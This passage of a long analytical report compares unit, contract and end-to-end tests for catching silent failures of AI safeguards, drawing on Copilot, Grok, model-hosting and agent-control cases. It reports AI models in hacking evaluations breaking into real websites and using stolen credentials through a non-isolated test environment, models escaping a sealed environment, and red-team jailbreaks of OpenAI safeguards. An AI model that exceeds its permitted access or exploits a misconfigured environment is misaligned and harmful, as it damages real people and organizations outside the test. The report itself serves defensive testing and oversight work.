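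The harm was probably modest, because people can already read their own drafts and sent messages. But organizations set this policy to keep Copilot from processing labelled text, and for at least three weeks it did not work for some of them.

A reader's comment prompted the blog's author to run his own end-to-end test. He wrote a message about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled it Confidential, sent it, and asked Copilot Chat what it could find about the project. Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. Microsoft's fix for the bug had already reached his organization, so the test passed.

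The test was still well designed. Copilot's answer showed that the search had found the message and that something had then withheld the text. If Copilot had found nothing, the author could not have told whether the policy had worked or the search had failed. Because he had sent the message himself, a copy would normally have gone into Sent Items, one of the two folders with the fault. The same test would probably have caught the fault if he had run it a few weeks earlier.

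A unit test of the policy logic would have checked that a message labelled Confidential is off limits. That rule was correct and didn't depend on the folder, so the test would have passed. Microsoft hasn't explained the code issue, so we can't easily tell which component's unit tests could have found it. An end-to-end test could have found it without that knowledge, by putting a labelled message in every folder and asking the AI system about each one. A tester who used only the inbox would have seen the policy work. The blog describes Microsoft's failure to cover Sent Items as surprising, since confidential messages obviously end up there.

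Of the four cases, this one best shows the value of end-to-end tests. The test costs almost nothing, any customer can run it without seeing Microsoft's code, and the fault seems to have been consistent enough for a few probes to find it.

### A test environment that was not isolated

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models had been taking hacking tests in an environment run by an outside organization. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking so that evaluators could measure what they were capable of. Isolation from the internet was therefore the main protection for people outside the test. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

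OpenAI (2026) reported a similar incident on 4 August, after Irregular, a company that tests its models, notified it on 29 July. In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site, found credentials and used them. The model appeared to treat the site as part of the simulation. It did not have to break out of the test environment, because the environment was already connected to the internet. Irregular mentioned related incidents with other labs' models in the same environment, and one of Anthropic's incidents also involved an invented target that shared its name with something real. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore probably describing the same misconfiguration.

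Anthropic found its three incidents only by reviewing old records. It began the review because OpenAI had disclosed a different incident, in which models used an unknown software flaw to escape from a sealed environment. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office refers to 141,006 runs that the company reviewed and asks which models and dates they covered. thezvi treats all of these as runs with open internet access, which would be much worse, but the letter's wording fits a review that included many runs in properly sealed environments.

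A simple test would have caught this. Before an exercise, someone could have tried to reach an outside address from inside the environment, and the attempt should have failed. A unit test of the configuration files would have provided weaker evidence, since correct files don't prove that the running environment uses them. An automated check of the live network settings might have worked as well as attempting a connection.

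Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in the environment and then try to escape, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration. It has since built a classifier for its internal evaluations that can block an escape attempt before the tool call runs.

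The false statement about internet access may have made matters worse. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have interpreted evidence of a real internet connection in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. Anthropic now recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the isolation fails and the description becomes false, though neither wording can block access.

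These were not products with ordinary users, and the case is not evidence about the safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT. It is still relevant to deployed agents because they may also depend on a network restriction that their operators have seen in a configuration file but never tested.

A test of isolation would not have helped in another incident that came to light the same week. The UK's AI Security Institute had given models internet access for a hacking exercise, and some of them acted against real people and organizations. A connectivity test would have found only the access that the institute intended. The institute's security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

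### Comparing the cases

The last two columns of the table are judgments made in hindsight, and the right test is easier to design once the fault is public.

| Failure | How long | How widely | Who noticed | Would a unit test have caught it? | Would an end-to-end test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's routing error | 5 August to 18 September 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later 16% in the worst hour | Users | Perhaps, with the right example | Yes, with many separate conversations |
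| Anthropic's corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Occasional replies from three models | Users | Unlikely | Yes, with many probes and a check for stray characters |
| Anthropic's compiler fault | 25 or 26 August to 12 September 2025 | Confirmed for one model, suspected for two more | Users | Only on the real chip, with the right settings | Perhaps, but the fault came and went |
| Anthropic's disabled classifiers | May 2025 to April 2026 | All traffic on the feedback platforms, about 133 million exchanges | Anthropic | No | Yes, with one probe, if someone had thought to test that surface |
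| Microsoft's Copilot policy | Unknown start; fix rolling out by 10 February 2026 | Two mail folders, in an unpublished number of organizations | Customers | Unclear, as Microsoft has not explained the cause | Yes, with a labelled message in each folder |
| Internet access in the test environment | Start date not given; found in July 2026 | Three known incidents for Anthropic, at least one for OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular, looking back | No | Yes, with one attempt to connect |

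The most dangerous faults in the table would have been among the easiest to detect. A single probe would have revealed the disabled classifiers, and another the open internet connection, because the protection was missing altogether. The operators had not thought to probe those places. More probes of Anthropic's public service would not have detected faults on the feedback platforms. By contrast, the three faults of 2025 were on surfaces that Anthropic tested all the time, and detecting them depended on the number and sensitivity of the tests.

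### Failures that never become public

The table is poor evidence of how often routine tests find enforcement failures, because it draws on published accounts of incidents. When a test catches a fault before release, an engineer fixes it and there is no incident to report. It is therefore almost inevitable that none of the published accounts credits a routine test with the discovery. Hundreds of faults may have been caught and fixed this way.

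The public record can also understate failures, because a failure enters it only if someone notices and publishes it. People are likely to notice faults that annoy users but unlikely to notice those that quietly permit something forbidden, especially if these also stop the logging. Anthropic could search for past misuse on its feedback platforms because it had kept the transcripts. A company that had deleted them might have found and corrected the flag without ever learning what had happened in the meantime.

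Publication also depends on the company. Anthropic appears in three of the four cases, which reflects its willingness to publish more than how its safeguards compare with those of other companies. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. Its own list is still incomplete, because it removed one incident entirely from the public version of the August report. According to a Claude model's review of part of the draft, Anthropic could have published that incident in a more abstract form.

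For the same reasons, nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases. We don't know how many deployed systems have comparable safeguards, or how many of those have failed unnoticed. The durations are also unrepresentative. People have many more chances to come across a fault that lasts eleven months than one that disappears with the next day's update, so the public record probably contains too few brief faults. It also omits faults that are still undiscovered, some of which may have lasted longer than any in the table.

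The cases show that such failures happen at large, well-funded companies and can last for months. Estimating how common they are would require testing live systems chosen regardless of whether anyone had reported a problem with them. Anthropic did something close to this after the July incidents, when it ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. The monitors found various misconfigured environments that models had made use of. None had led to a break-in elsewhere, so they would probably have stayed unknown without the search.

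## What do outsiders find when they test live systems?

Journalists, academics and government institutes can test a live system without waiting for an incident. What they can learn depends largely on whether they have only a chat window or can also see the operator's internal records.

### Press tests of Grok's image limits

In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make many sexualized images of real women and some children. Grok answers posts on the social network X and also has its own website and app. xAI's first restriction applied only on X. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that users on X were being asked to pay for image generation, while the standalone app still generated images for non-subscribers.

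On 14 January the company announced technical measures against editing real people into revealing clothing. It promised limits on "the Grok account" for all users, including paying ones, in a statement quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*. Read narrowly, this covers only the account that replies on X.

Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* describes how nine reporters then gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed, and asked it to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They often added that the person had not consented or was especially vulnerable. Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. Its public account on X was no longer producing as many of these images, so someone who tested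 only that account might have concluded that the new limits worked.

The reporters also sent identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which all declined. This comparison shows that other companies' safeguards could handle these requests.

Grok's compliance rate fell from 82% to 67% between the two rounds, but Reuters could not determine whether a model change, a policy change or randomness caused the drop. With so few prompts, a gap at least this large would appear in about one comparison in ten even if nothing had changed.

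Other investigations found gaps outside X. The LBC journalist Cristina Diciu described a Guardian test in which reporters used the standalone app to turn photographs of clothed women into clips of them stripping to bikinis. The reporters could still post these clips on X. Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reported that the non-profit AI Forensics had analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) described a review of hundreds of public links to Grok's creations, dozens of which led to sexualized images or videos.

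These last two counts can't give a failure rate, because they include only what people had already made with Grok, not the requests it refused. The links WIRED reviewed also didn't show when the images were created, so some may have been older than the restrictions.

### Do hosts of the same model behave alike?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so many companies sell access to the same one. A host can alter the model, or leave out checks that another host runs around it. A shop that moves its assistant to a cheaper host could therefore see an unexpected change in the assistant's behaviour.

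In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin ran an early test of this, reported in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) run by nine companies, all offering versions of Meta's Llama models. In the main task, they had each endpoint continue 25 Wikipedia passages, ten times each. They also ran Meta's published weights on the same passages and compared the two sets of replies.

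They measured agreement between two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same character. They took the average agreement among the host's replies, added the average agreement among the reference replies, and subtracted twice the average agreement between the two sets. The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution and larger if they don't. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

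Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed detectably from Meta's weights. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test, which the paper discloses.)

The researchers didn't select these endpoints from a list of known incidents, so 11 in 31 is closer to a real failure rate than anything in the incident record. But it counts endpoints that differed from the reference, and a difference need not involve safety. The host may have compressed the model to save money or added a hidden watermark to its text. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that even honest hosts don't all serve a model the same way, so a good audit has to tolerate legitimate differences.

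Allowing for legitimate differences in sampling settings makes cheating harder to detect, especially if a host sends only a tenth of requests to a cheaper model. Other tests, adjusted to accept the same settings, had no power to detect this with 200 requests. *API-TAIL* counts individual replies that remain unusual for the claimed model across a range of sampling settings. It detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trial settings, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. If a safety filter is missing from one server in ten, a tester likewise has to look for the few abnormal replies, because the average reply may look normal.

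*KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its trial and wrongly rejected none of 16 genuine endpoints. But a method that wrongly rejected one genuine endpoint in ten would still accept all 16 about 19% of the time. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one request per prompt and works with natural questions, which makes it harder for a dishonest host to recognize the audit and behave well during it.

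In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied shadow APIs, which resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the requests go. They found 17 of these services, used in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models on each of three popular ones. In 11 of the 24 cases, the replies matched a different model from the one advertised. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of genuine cases and missed 5% of substitutions.

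The researchers sent harmful requests disguised with known jailbreaks and had another model score how harmful the answers were. The services gave more harmful answers than the official APIs in some tests and less harmful answers in others. With GPT-5-mini, one service scored 0.04 on one attack, compared with 0.02 for OpenAI's own API. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three services scored about 0.67 on another attack, well below the official API's 0.90.

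The harmfulness scores don't establish that those three services had better safeguards, because the score depends on whether an answer is valid as well as harmful. A service that answers badly can therefore look safe, and these three answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official API. Zhang and colleagues don't infer causes from the scores, and they limit their conclusions to the three services they audited.

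### A check that one host had and another lacked

The clearest case of missing enforcement among these comparisons involves tool calls. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models and sells access to them. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that the company built a public test because Kimi K2's performance was inconsistent across hosts, and customers had no easy way to check it. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service.

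An engineer ran this test on vLLM, an open-source program for running models, and published the results in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. In about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no invalid ones. The same model on vLLM produced 218 valid calls.

The engineer traced the problem to three faults in how vLLM worked with the model. vLLM silently dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. It also converted empty messages into a form the model's template couldn't handle, and discarded some tool calls because their identifiers had an unexpected format.

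Fixing the main faults raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000, but more than 300 calls were still invalid. The model sometimes called tools that weren't in the current request, such as an image generator that appeared only in the conversation's history. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools in the request, but vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

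Suppose the shop offers its refund tool only to customers who have signed in, and moves its assistant from Moonshot's service to a copy it runs itself on vLLM. The model might now call the refund tool for someone who has signed out, because the tool appears earlier in the conversation. The tool runtime could still block the refund if it checks again whether the call is allowed. The shop would have lost a safeguard it may never have known it had, and its unit tests would give the same results as before.

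Moonshot has since expanded the test to six benchmarks. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread gaps between Moonshot's service and other hosts, though the company has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells the official version. The new test first checks whether a host enforces the required settings, and stops if it doesn't. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so a small customer is unlikely to repeat it every day.

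### Telling a missing filter from a weak one

The vLLM engineer could find the causes because the software was open, but the journalists testing Grok could see only their requests and its outputs. Of their 98 requests, 24 did not produce the requested image, and only seven of those returned a message calling the request inappropriate. In the other 17 cases, Grok didn't respond, returned a generic error or generated pictures of different people, so an outsider can't be sure that any rule took effect.

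The 74 images that Grok did produce also have several possible explanations. The chatbot may have had no filter for such images, or its filter may have misclassified them, classified them correctly but only logged the result, or crashed and let them through. xAI's rules may also have allowed them. Each explanation calls for a different repair. Connecting a missing filter may take one line of configuration, while improving a weak one may require new training data.

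More probes can help show whether a filter is running, but only under favorable conditions. Suppose a model refuses 80% of a kind of forbidden request by itself, and an output filter catches 90% of the forbidden answers that remain. Then 2% of requests succeed when the filter is running and 20% when it isn't. A tester who sends 50 requests should expect one success in the first case and ten in the second, an easy difference to detect. If the filter catches only 10% of those answers, the success rates are 18% and 20%, and distinguishing them takes thousands of requests. An outsider usually knows neither the model's refusal rate nor the filter's catch rate, so even ten successes in 50 could come from a less cautious model with a working filter.

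An output filter is hard to test with the most blatant requests. Even a weak filter should catch the answers, but the model is also most likely to refuse these requests, and then the filter has no forbidden answer to check. The shop's card rule is easier to test because a model has little reason to refuse to repeat a dummy card number. If the number always comes back intact, even when written plainly, the filter is probably missing or not blocking anything. If it comes back only in unusual formats, a filter is probably running but has gaps.

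Error messages could settle some of these cases if hosts used them consistently. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, measured hosts of open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025 and found that they often didn't. When a request failed, some hosts reported success but returned an empty reply, and others put an error message inside a response marked as successful. An automated test could count either as a correct refusal. The researchers give the frequency of each pattern only in broad terms such as "very high", and several of them work for the company whose service collected the data. An engineer can still check any particular host for both patterns.

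### Testers with inside access

Government institutes sometimes get information that journalists lack. From May to August 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off selected protections so that the testers could examine the others separately.

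The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by making engineering changes to its products, to others by fixing how it had implemented policy enforcement, and to others by training its classifiers further. Only the further training is clear evidence of a weak filter. OpenAI said the end-to-end testing was especially helpful because it revealed product configurations in which malicious content could enter or leave without triggering moderation.

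This is among the most direct public evidence that end-to-end tests find missing enforcement, and it comes from the company that had to make the repairs. The evidence is limited, though, because OpenAI doesn't say how many of these configurations there were, which products they affected or how long they had existed. Because much of the work was on prototypes, OpenAI may have fixed some of the configurations before any customer used them. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access but lists no findings.

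OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have had this access, and that its system for banning accounts was off during the tests. Late in the testing, finding an attack that worked everywhere required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would normally lead to a ban. This is a good reason not to treat every finding as a practical danger, but it is less reassuring about the faulty configurations, because content that never triggers moderation produces no flags.

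OpenAI's account also reports that CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

Even testers with inside access can't always determine how well a system's safeguards work. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the British institute later found, in six hours of work, a jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking requests. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final ones worked because of a configuration issue in the deployed version.

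### Comparing a control's log with what happened

A control's own log may be wrong or incomplete, so a tester also needs an independent record. The *guardscope* project of Toyoda and colleagues gets this record from the operating system. The researchers installed real control products in their own test deployments, so their results describe how the products behave rather than how any particular company has configured them.

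The 15 routes include tool calls, files that the agent's software writes directly, network connections and work handed to another agent. Three of the designs between no control and a kernel check put a gateway between the agent and its tools. Another three put checks inside the agent's software, and one of these also adds a gateway.

Each test run replays a script of 15 actions, which cover four of the 15 routes, through real agent software. No language model takes part, so every run attempts the same actions. Before the script starts, the control must refuse one action that its policy forbids, and the refusal must appear in its log. Otherwise, a control that hadn't finished starting up would look like one that misses everything.

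During the run, a separate sensor in the kernel records what the agent's software does, and the researchers check the control's log against this record. If an action took effect but the log contains no decision on it, the action bypassed the control. For each denial in the log, the kernel record must show that the action didn't happen. The shop could similarly compare its log of held refunds with its bank statement.

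| Where the control sits | The 7 tool calls | The 8 other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tools reached over HTTP | Only the HTTP calls checked | None checked |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | Only the HTTP calls checked | Two network actions prevented, the rest unchecked |
| Gateway for all tools, with direct network access blocked | All checked | Two network actions prevented, the rest unchecked |
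| Inside the agent's software, with or without a gateway | All checked | None checked |
| Operating system's kernel | None checked | Seven checked, one missed |

Adding a gateway to the checks inside the agent's software gave the operator more information about each tool call but covered no additional actions. Eight of the 15 actions, including writing files and accessing credentials, still took effect without any policy decision. The kernel control had nearly the opposite coverage. Together, the two kinds of control could have checked 14 of the actions, although the researchers didn't run that combination.

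The kernel result also shows why measuring is worthwhile. In principle, a control at the kernel can check 13 of the 15 routes unconditionally. ActPlane, the product tested, checked seven of the 15 actions because it monitors only some of the operations that pass through the kernel. It also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions with reported results, so a routine system update might leave an operator without it.

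The measurements matched the researchers' predictions for the tested actions. But Toyoda and colleagues measured whether a control judged each action, not whether it judged correctly. A control that examined all 15 actions and approved every one would get a perfect score for coverage.

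## How many production failures could unit tests have caught?

Live probes and kernel sensors take far more work than unit tests, so if unit tests could catch most production failures, a team would do better to write more of them instead. The best evidence that they could is *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), in which Yuan, Luo and colleagues studied failures in databases and similar software and judged that a unit test could reproduce 77% of them.

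### Reproducing a failure that somebody has reported

Yuan and colleagues studied failures in five widely used open-source systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. The systems' issue trackers held 17,216 failure reports. The researchers randomly sampled 198 severe failures from 2010 or later that developers had confirmed, excluding any that seemed to come from a developer's own testing. Two people examined each failure separately before agreeing on how to classify it.

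The researchers judged that a unit test could reproduce 153 of the 198 failures. The share ranged from 58% for Redis, whose test framework can't simulate a crashed machine, to 87% for MapReduce. They reproduced only 73 failures themselves, so for at least 80 of the 153 they relied on reading reports, logs and code. Their judgment is still plausible, because 98% of the failures can occur with three machines or fewer, 74% happen every time the same events occur in the same order, and none depended on the particular contents of a user's data. The last finding may not apply to AI systems, since a filter built on a language model can catch one wording of a request and miss another.

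Yuan and colleagues also use "unit test" broadly. In one HBase failure, the main server lost contact with a storage server, treated it as dead and began recovering its data from its log. The storage server then came back, started a new log and accepted more data. The main server had recovered only the old log, so the new data was lost when another server took over. The test for this failure starts three real HBase processes and reproduces these events, so it is an integration test by the definitions above. Since 63% of the failures need at least two machines, many of the other tests would probably be integration tests too.

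HBase's developers wrote that test as part of the repair, when they already knew which events to include and in what order. Writing it beforehand would have been much harder. Of the 198 failures, 77% needed at least two events, and the order mattered in 88% of those. One HDFS failure occurred only if a user uploaded data and then added to it, and an operator then started another machine. Developers test such common operations heavily but had apparently not tested that sequence.

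All five systems had already gone through thorough unit testing, so the 198 failures in the sample are ones those tests missed. The sample excludes any faults the developers' tests caught before release, and there may have been thousands.

The 48 catastrophic failures in the sample, which affected all or most users, are a better guide to what tests could have caught. In 92% of them, the software detected an error that need not have been serious and then handled it wrongly. Yuan and colleagues concluded that simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the fault in 58% of the 48, or about 28 failures, which is 14% of the whole sample. Such tests only need to make each error handler run, so a developer can write them without foreseeing the failure. The researchers didn't repeat this analysis for the other 150 failures, but wrong error handling contributed to only a quarter of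 those, so tests of this kind could have caught at most about a third of all 198.

These tests are valuable for safety rules because an error handler is often where a check fails open. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the handler ignored the error or only logged it. The shop would make the same mistake if its refund code logged a crash in the approval queue and then paid the refund anyway. One unit test with a mock queue that raises an error would catch this.

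A static checker, which reads code without running it, might catch faulty error handlers with even less effort than unit tests. Yuan and colleagues wrote one called Aspirator, which looks for a few patterns, such as handlers that are empty or only write to a log. It took at most 15 seconds per system and found 121 new bugs in nine systems. It also flagged 379 doubtful practices and raised 115 false alarms.

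The sample probably underrepresents configuration faults, which caused several of the AI failures described earlier. Configuration changes helped trigger 23% of the 198 failures, but the researchers took failures only from software bug trackers, and users more often report misconfigurations in discussion forums. At Google, configuration changes are the leading cause of major outages, including a global outage in 2013 that began with an untested network configuration.

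### Faults between systems that each work correctly

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari et al., 2023) examines failures in which each system meets its own specification but their interaction causes the failure. In one Google outage, a deregistered monitor reported zero usage for the service that handles user IDs. The quota system took zero as the expected load and cut the service's capacity, which disrupted YouTube and Gmail. Unit tests of both the monitor and the quota system could have passed.

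The researchers read 55 public incident reports: 20 recent ones each from Google and Microsoft Azure, and all 15 of Amazon's published summaries. They classified 11 of the 55 (20%) as interaction failures. These lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes. Cloud companies usually publish only their most severe incidents, so the share among ordinary ones may differ. Unit tests would not necessarily have caught the other 80%, which had many different causes.

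Public reports contain little technical detail, so Tang and colleagues also searched the issue trackers of seven open-source systems. They found 1,428 serious, resolved issues that mentioned at least two of the systems, sampled 360 and identified 120 interaction failures. The search favored issues involving two systems, so this third of the sample isn't a share of all failures. The paper also reports 37% for open-source systems. That figure seems to come from 39 of 105 issues that an earlier study had marked as possibly crossing between systems, so it isn't a share of all failures either.

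Some of the 120 failures closely resemble the enforcement faults in AI products. Of the 30 that involved configuration, 18 occurred because a setting was lost or overridden between systems, much as an agent's guardrail on Microsoft's Foundry replaces the model's. But 89 of the 120 made something crash, so people noticed them. A safety check that never runs doesn't crash anything, and Tang and colleagues warn that their data may contain too few silent failures.

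Existing tests rarely cover these interactions. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests involved the other systems it depends on, and each used one fixed version, which might not be the one a customer runs. The researchers then wrote a simple test for Spark and Hive, two data systems often used together. It wrote 422 values through one interface and read them back through another. This exposed 15 discrepancies, although developers had already fixed many similar problems. Nine of the 15 had been acknowledged by the time of publication. Changing the default settings would resolve some of the 15.

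The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. The HBase test starts several real processes and the Spark test joins two real systems, but neither test needs a live deployment. Together, the studies are good evidence for integration tests and weaker evidence for unit tests with mocks or for probes of a production system. Neither study measures how often a check is missing from one of a system's entry points.

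There is less evidence about AI services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) identifies infrastructure as the primary cause of incidents at Microsoft. Unit tests of policy logic would not catch infrastructure faults, but many of those incidents were presumably outages, in which no safety rule stopped working. There seems to be no similar count for agent software. The AI incidents described earlier include none that a unit test would clearly have caught, but they can't be used to estimate what share of failures unit tests would catch.

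### The case for few end-to-end tests

Even if unit tests miss many failures, a team might be wise to write few end-to-end tests. Engineers often justify this with the test pyramid, which Mike Cohn described in a 2009 book. The pyramid has many unit tests at the base, fewer tests of the application's services in the middle, and as few user interface tests as possible at the top.

Mountain Goat Software's *The Forgotten Layer of the Test Automation Pyramid* gives the example of a calculator. An engineer who tests a dozen multiplications by pressing on-screen buttons also tests the same buttons a dozen times, so it is more efficient to test most of the multiplications directly. The shop can divide its tests similarly. Unit tests can try refunds of $199, $200 and $201, and a probe on each surface can check whether the rule is connected there at all.

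The test pyramid assumes that broad tests are slower, more expensive and more brittle than narrow ones, as Fowler (2012) states openly in *Test Pyramid*. He adds that a team wouldn't need the narrow tests if its broad ones were fast, reliable and easy to change.

*Just Say No to More End-to-End Tests* (Wacker, 2015), a post on Google's testing blog, describes an invented team based on several real ones. The team is building an online document editor and requires 90% of its end-to-end tests to pass before it considers the features complete. One day before the deadline, only 5% pass, because signing in is broken and almost every test signs in. Over the following week, a partner's faulty release, a bad fix and a hardware failure spoil the results. The team finishes a week late with 89.54% of tests passing, which it rounds up to 90%.

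The tests found real bugs, but Wacker argues that users benefit only when somebody fixes a bug, so a good test should be fast and reliable and show where the fault is. The post gives Google's rule of thumb of 70% unit tests, 20% integration tests and 10% end-to-end tests. adequatica's *Core Takeaway on Designing Automation Test Suites from «Software Engineering at Google»* (2025) gives a later version of roughly 80%, 15% and 5%.

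Either split allows plenty of end-to-end tests for enforcement. If the shop had 500 tests, 25 or 50 of them could be end-to-end. Checking two rules on three surfaces takes six tests, or twelve if each forbidden request is paired with an innocent one. A reply under Wacker's post, apparently from Wacker, suggests imagining that you can write only ten end-to-end tests and asking where they should go. Bender (2016), in a *Testing on the Toilet* post on Google's testing blog, calls end-to-end tests "a critical part of a balanced testing diet", but agrees that they are slower and flakier and take more work to maintain.

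Wacker's point about speed applies to AI systems during development. Wacker considers a tenth of a second slow for a unit test, and a model may well take longer to begin its reply. But much of the delay for the hypothetical team in the post came from building and deploying the whole product every night before testing it. Probing a system already in use avoids this wait, although any fault found may already have affected customers.

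End-to-end tests are probably less reliable for AI systems than for a document editor. The shop's assistant might ask the customer a question instead of requesting the refund, and then the probe never reaches the rule. Checking the payment account rather than the wording of the reply removes some of the variation in results, but the model may still act differently on each run.

End-to-end tests are also bad at locating faults in AI systems. If $250 leaves the account, the cause could be in the surface, the configuration, the tool runtime or the approval queue. But the shop can act before it finds the cause, by switching off the refund tool and sending every request to a human. A failed safety test can therefore protect people before anyone fixes the bug, which weakens Wacker's argument that only the fix has value.

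The argument is weakest where Wacker says that a team should want a test to catch each bug "because the user will find the bug if the test does not". A user would notice that an editor can't save documents, but a customer has no reason to report a refund that the shop should have held.

Wacker also questions writing an end-to-end test when a smaller integration test can detect the same bug. Pirocanac (2021) notes that integration tests have fewer dependencies, which makes them faster and more reliable. They are a good choice when engineers know which components should work together. But a team that forgot to connect its phone app to the output filter is unlikely to have written a test of the two together. An engineer can write an end-to-end test for the phone app knowing only that the app exists and that the card rule applies to it.

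### Contract tests

A contract test checks that two components agree on how they will communicate, without running them together. In the common method that Google describes, the team that writes the calling code records what it expects: for this input, the service returns that output. The calling code's tests use the recorded answers in a mock, and the service's own tests check that the real service returns them. Pact and Spring Cloud Contract are public tools for doing this. For the shop, a contract between the refund code and the approval queue might look like this:

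```python
CONTRACT = [("A17", False), ("B22", True)]  # order, approved?

def test_refund_code_against_contract():
    for order_id, approved in CONTRACT:
        approvals = Mock()
        approvals.has.return_value = approved
        call = ToolCall(order_id=order_id, amount_usd=250)
        expected = "refunded" if approved else "held for approval"
        assert run_refund(call, approvals, Mock()) == expected

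def test_real_queue_against_contract():
    queue = ApprovalQueue(database_with_only_B22_approved())
    for order_id, approved in CONTRACT:
        assert queue.has(order_id) is approved
```

The second test would catch the faulty queue described earlier, which returned a placeholder that Python treats as true. The placeholder is not `False`, so the test would fail on the first order. Neither test needs a model, a gateway or a live payment account.

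Google's engineers adopted something similar for one large system. According to BestHub, they first tried to break their large end-to-end tests into tests of single features, but the code was too tightly coupled. They then tried to mock the unneeded services, but the system depended on more than 200 services that kept changing, and maintaining the mocks became the new burden. They finally split each end-to-end test into two parts, including one that tests the calling code alone, with stand-ins for the services. An engineer commenting on Google Testing Blog's *What Test Engineers Do at Google* (2016) recommends Pact as a good public implementation of the same principles.

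Google more often runs a large test that records real traffic between services, then replays the recording in small tests. Mocks built from the recording behave more like the real service than mocks based on an engineer's guesses. When the calling code starts sending new kinds of requests, someone has to make a new recording.

Contracts work best between the ordinary programs in an AI system. They are less useful for a model, which may give different outputs for the same input. A contract can still specify the names and types of the fields in a tool call, and Moonshot's public test of the companies that host its models does roughly this. But a contract, like a mock, can't reveal that the phone app is missing a filter.

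### Testing recorded agent runs

Engineers can also test an agent's past behavior whenever they build the software, without calling a model. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) presents a tool that checks a trace, a record of the agent's tool calls, their results and its final answer. The tool checks whether the agent used only permitted tools and parameters, whether identifiers, quotations and numbers in the answer appear in the tool results, and whether the calls came in an acceptable order.

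Gupta wrote 55 cases, of which 30 contain a fault and 25 are controls that should pass. The tool caught every fault and passed every control. Each of the three kinds of check caught only ten faults by itself, because Gupta had made each fault visible to just one kind. In one case, a user asks the agent to search support tickets, but the agent closes a ticket and truthfully reports this. The answer matches the tool results, so only the check on permitted tools catches the fault.

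These tests take very little time to run. Checking a case took 3.4 microseconds on average, and the whole experiment ran in about a sixth of a second.

But the perfect score shows only that the tool recognizes faults its author had in mind. The tests used a stand-in agent that returned the same stored trace each time instead of running a model, so they would still pass after an update that made the real agent close tickets at random. Gupta acknowledges this and proposes recording new traces from each version of the agent, but did not test that procedure.

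Fresh traces would be much better evidence about the agent but still limited evidence about enforcement. The tool doesn't check whether a trace is complete, so it would miss any action that the recorder missed. A forbidden call in a trace also doesn't show whether another part of the production stack would have blocked it.

### The cheapest test for each fault

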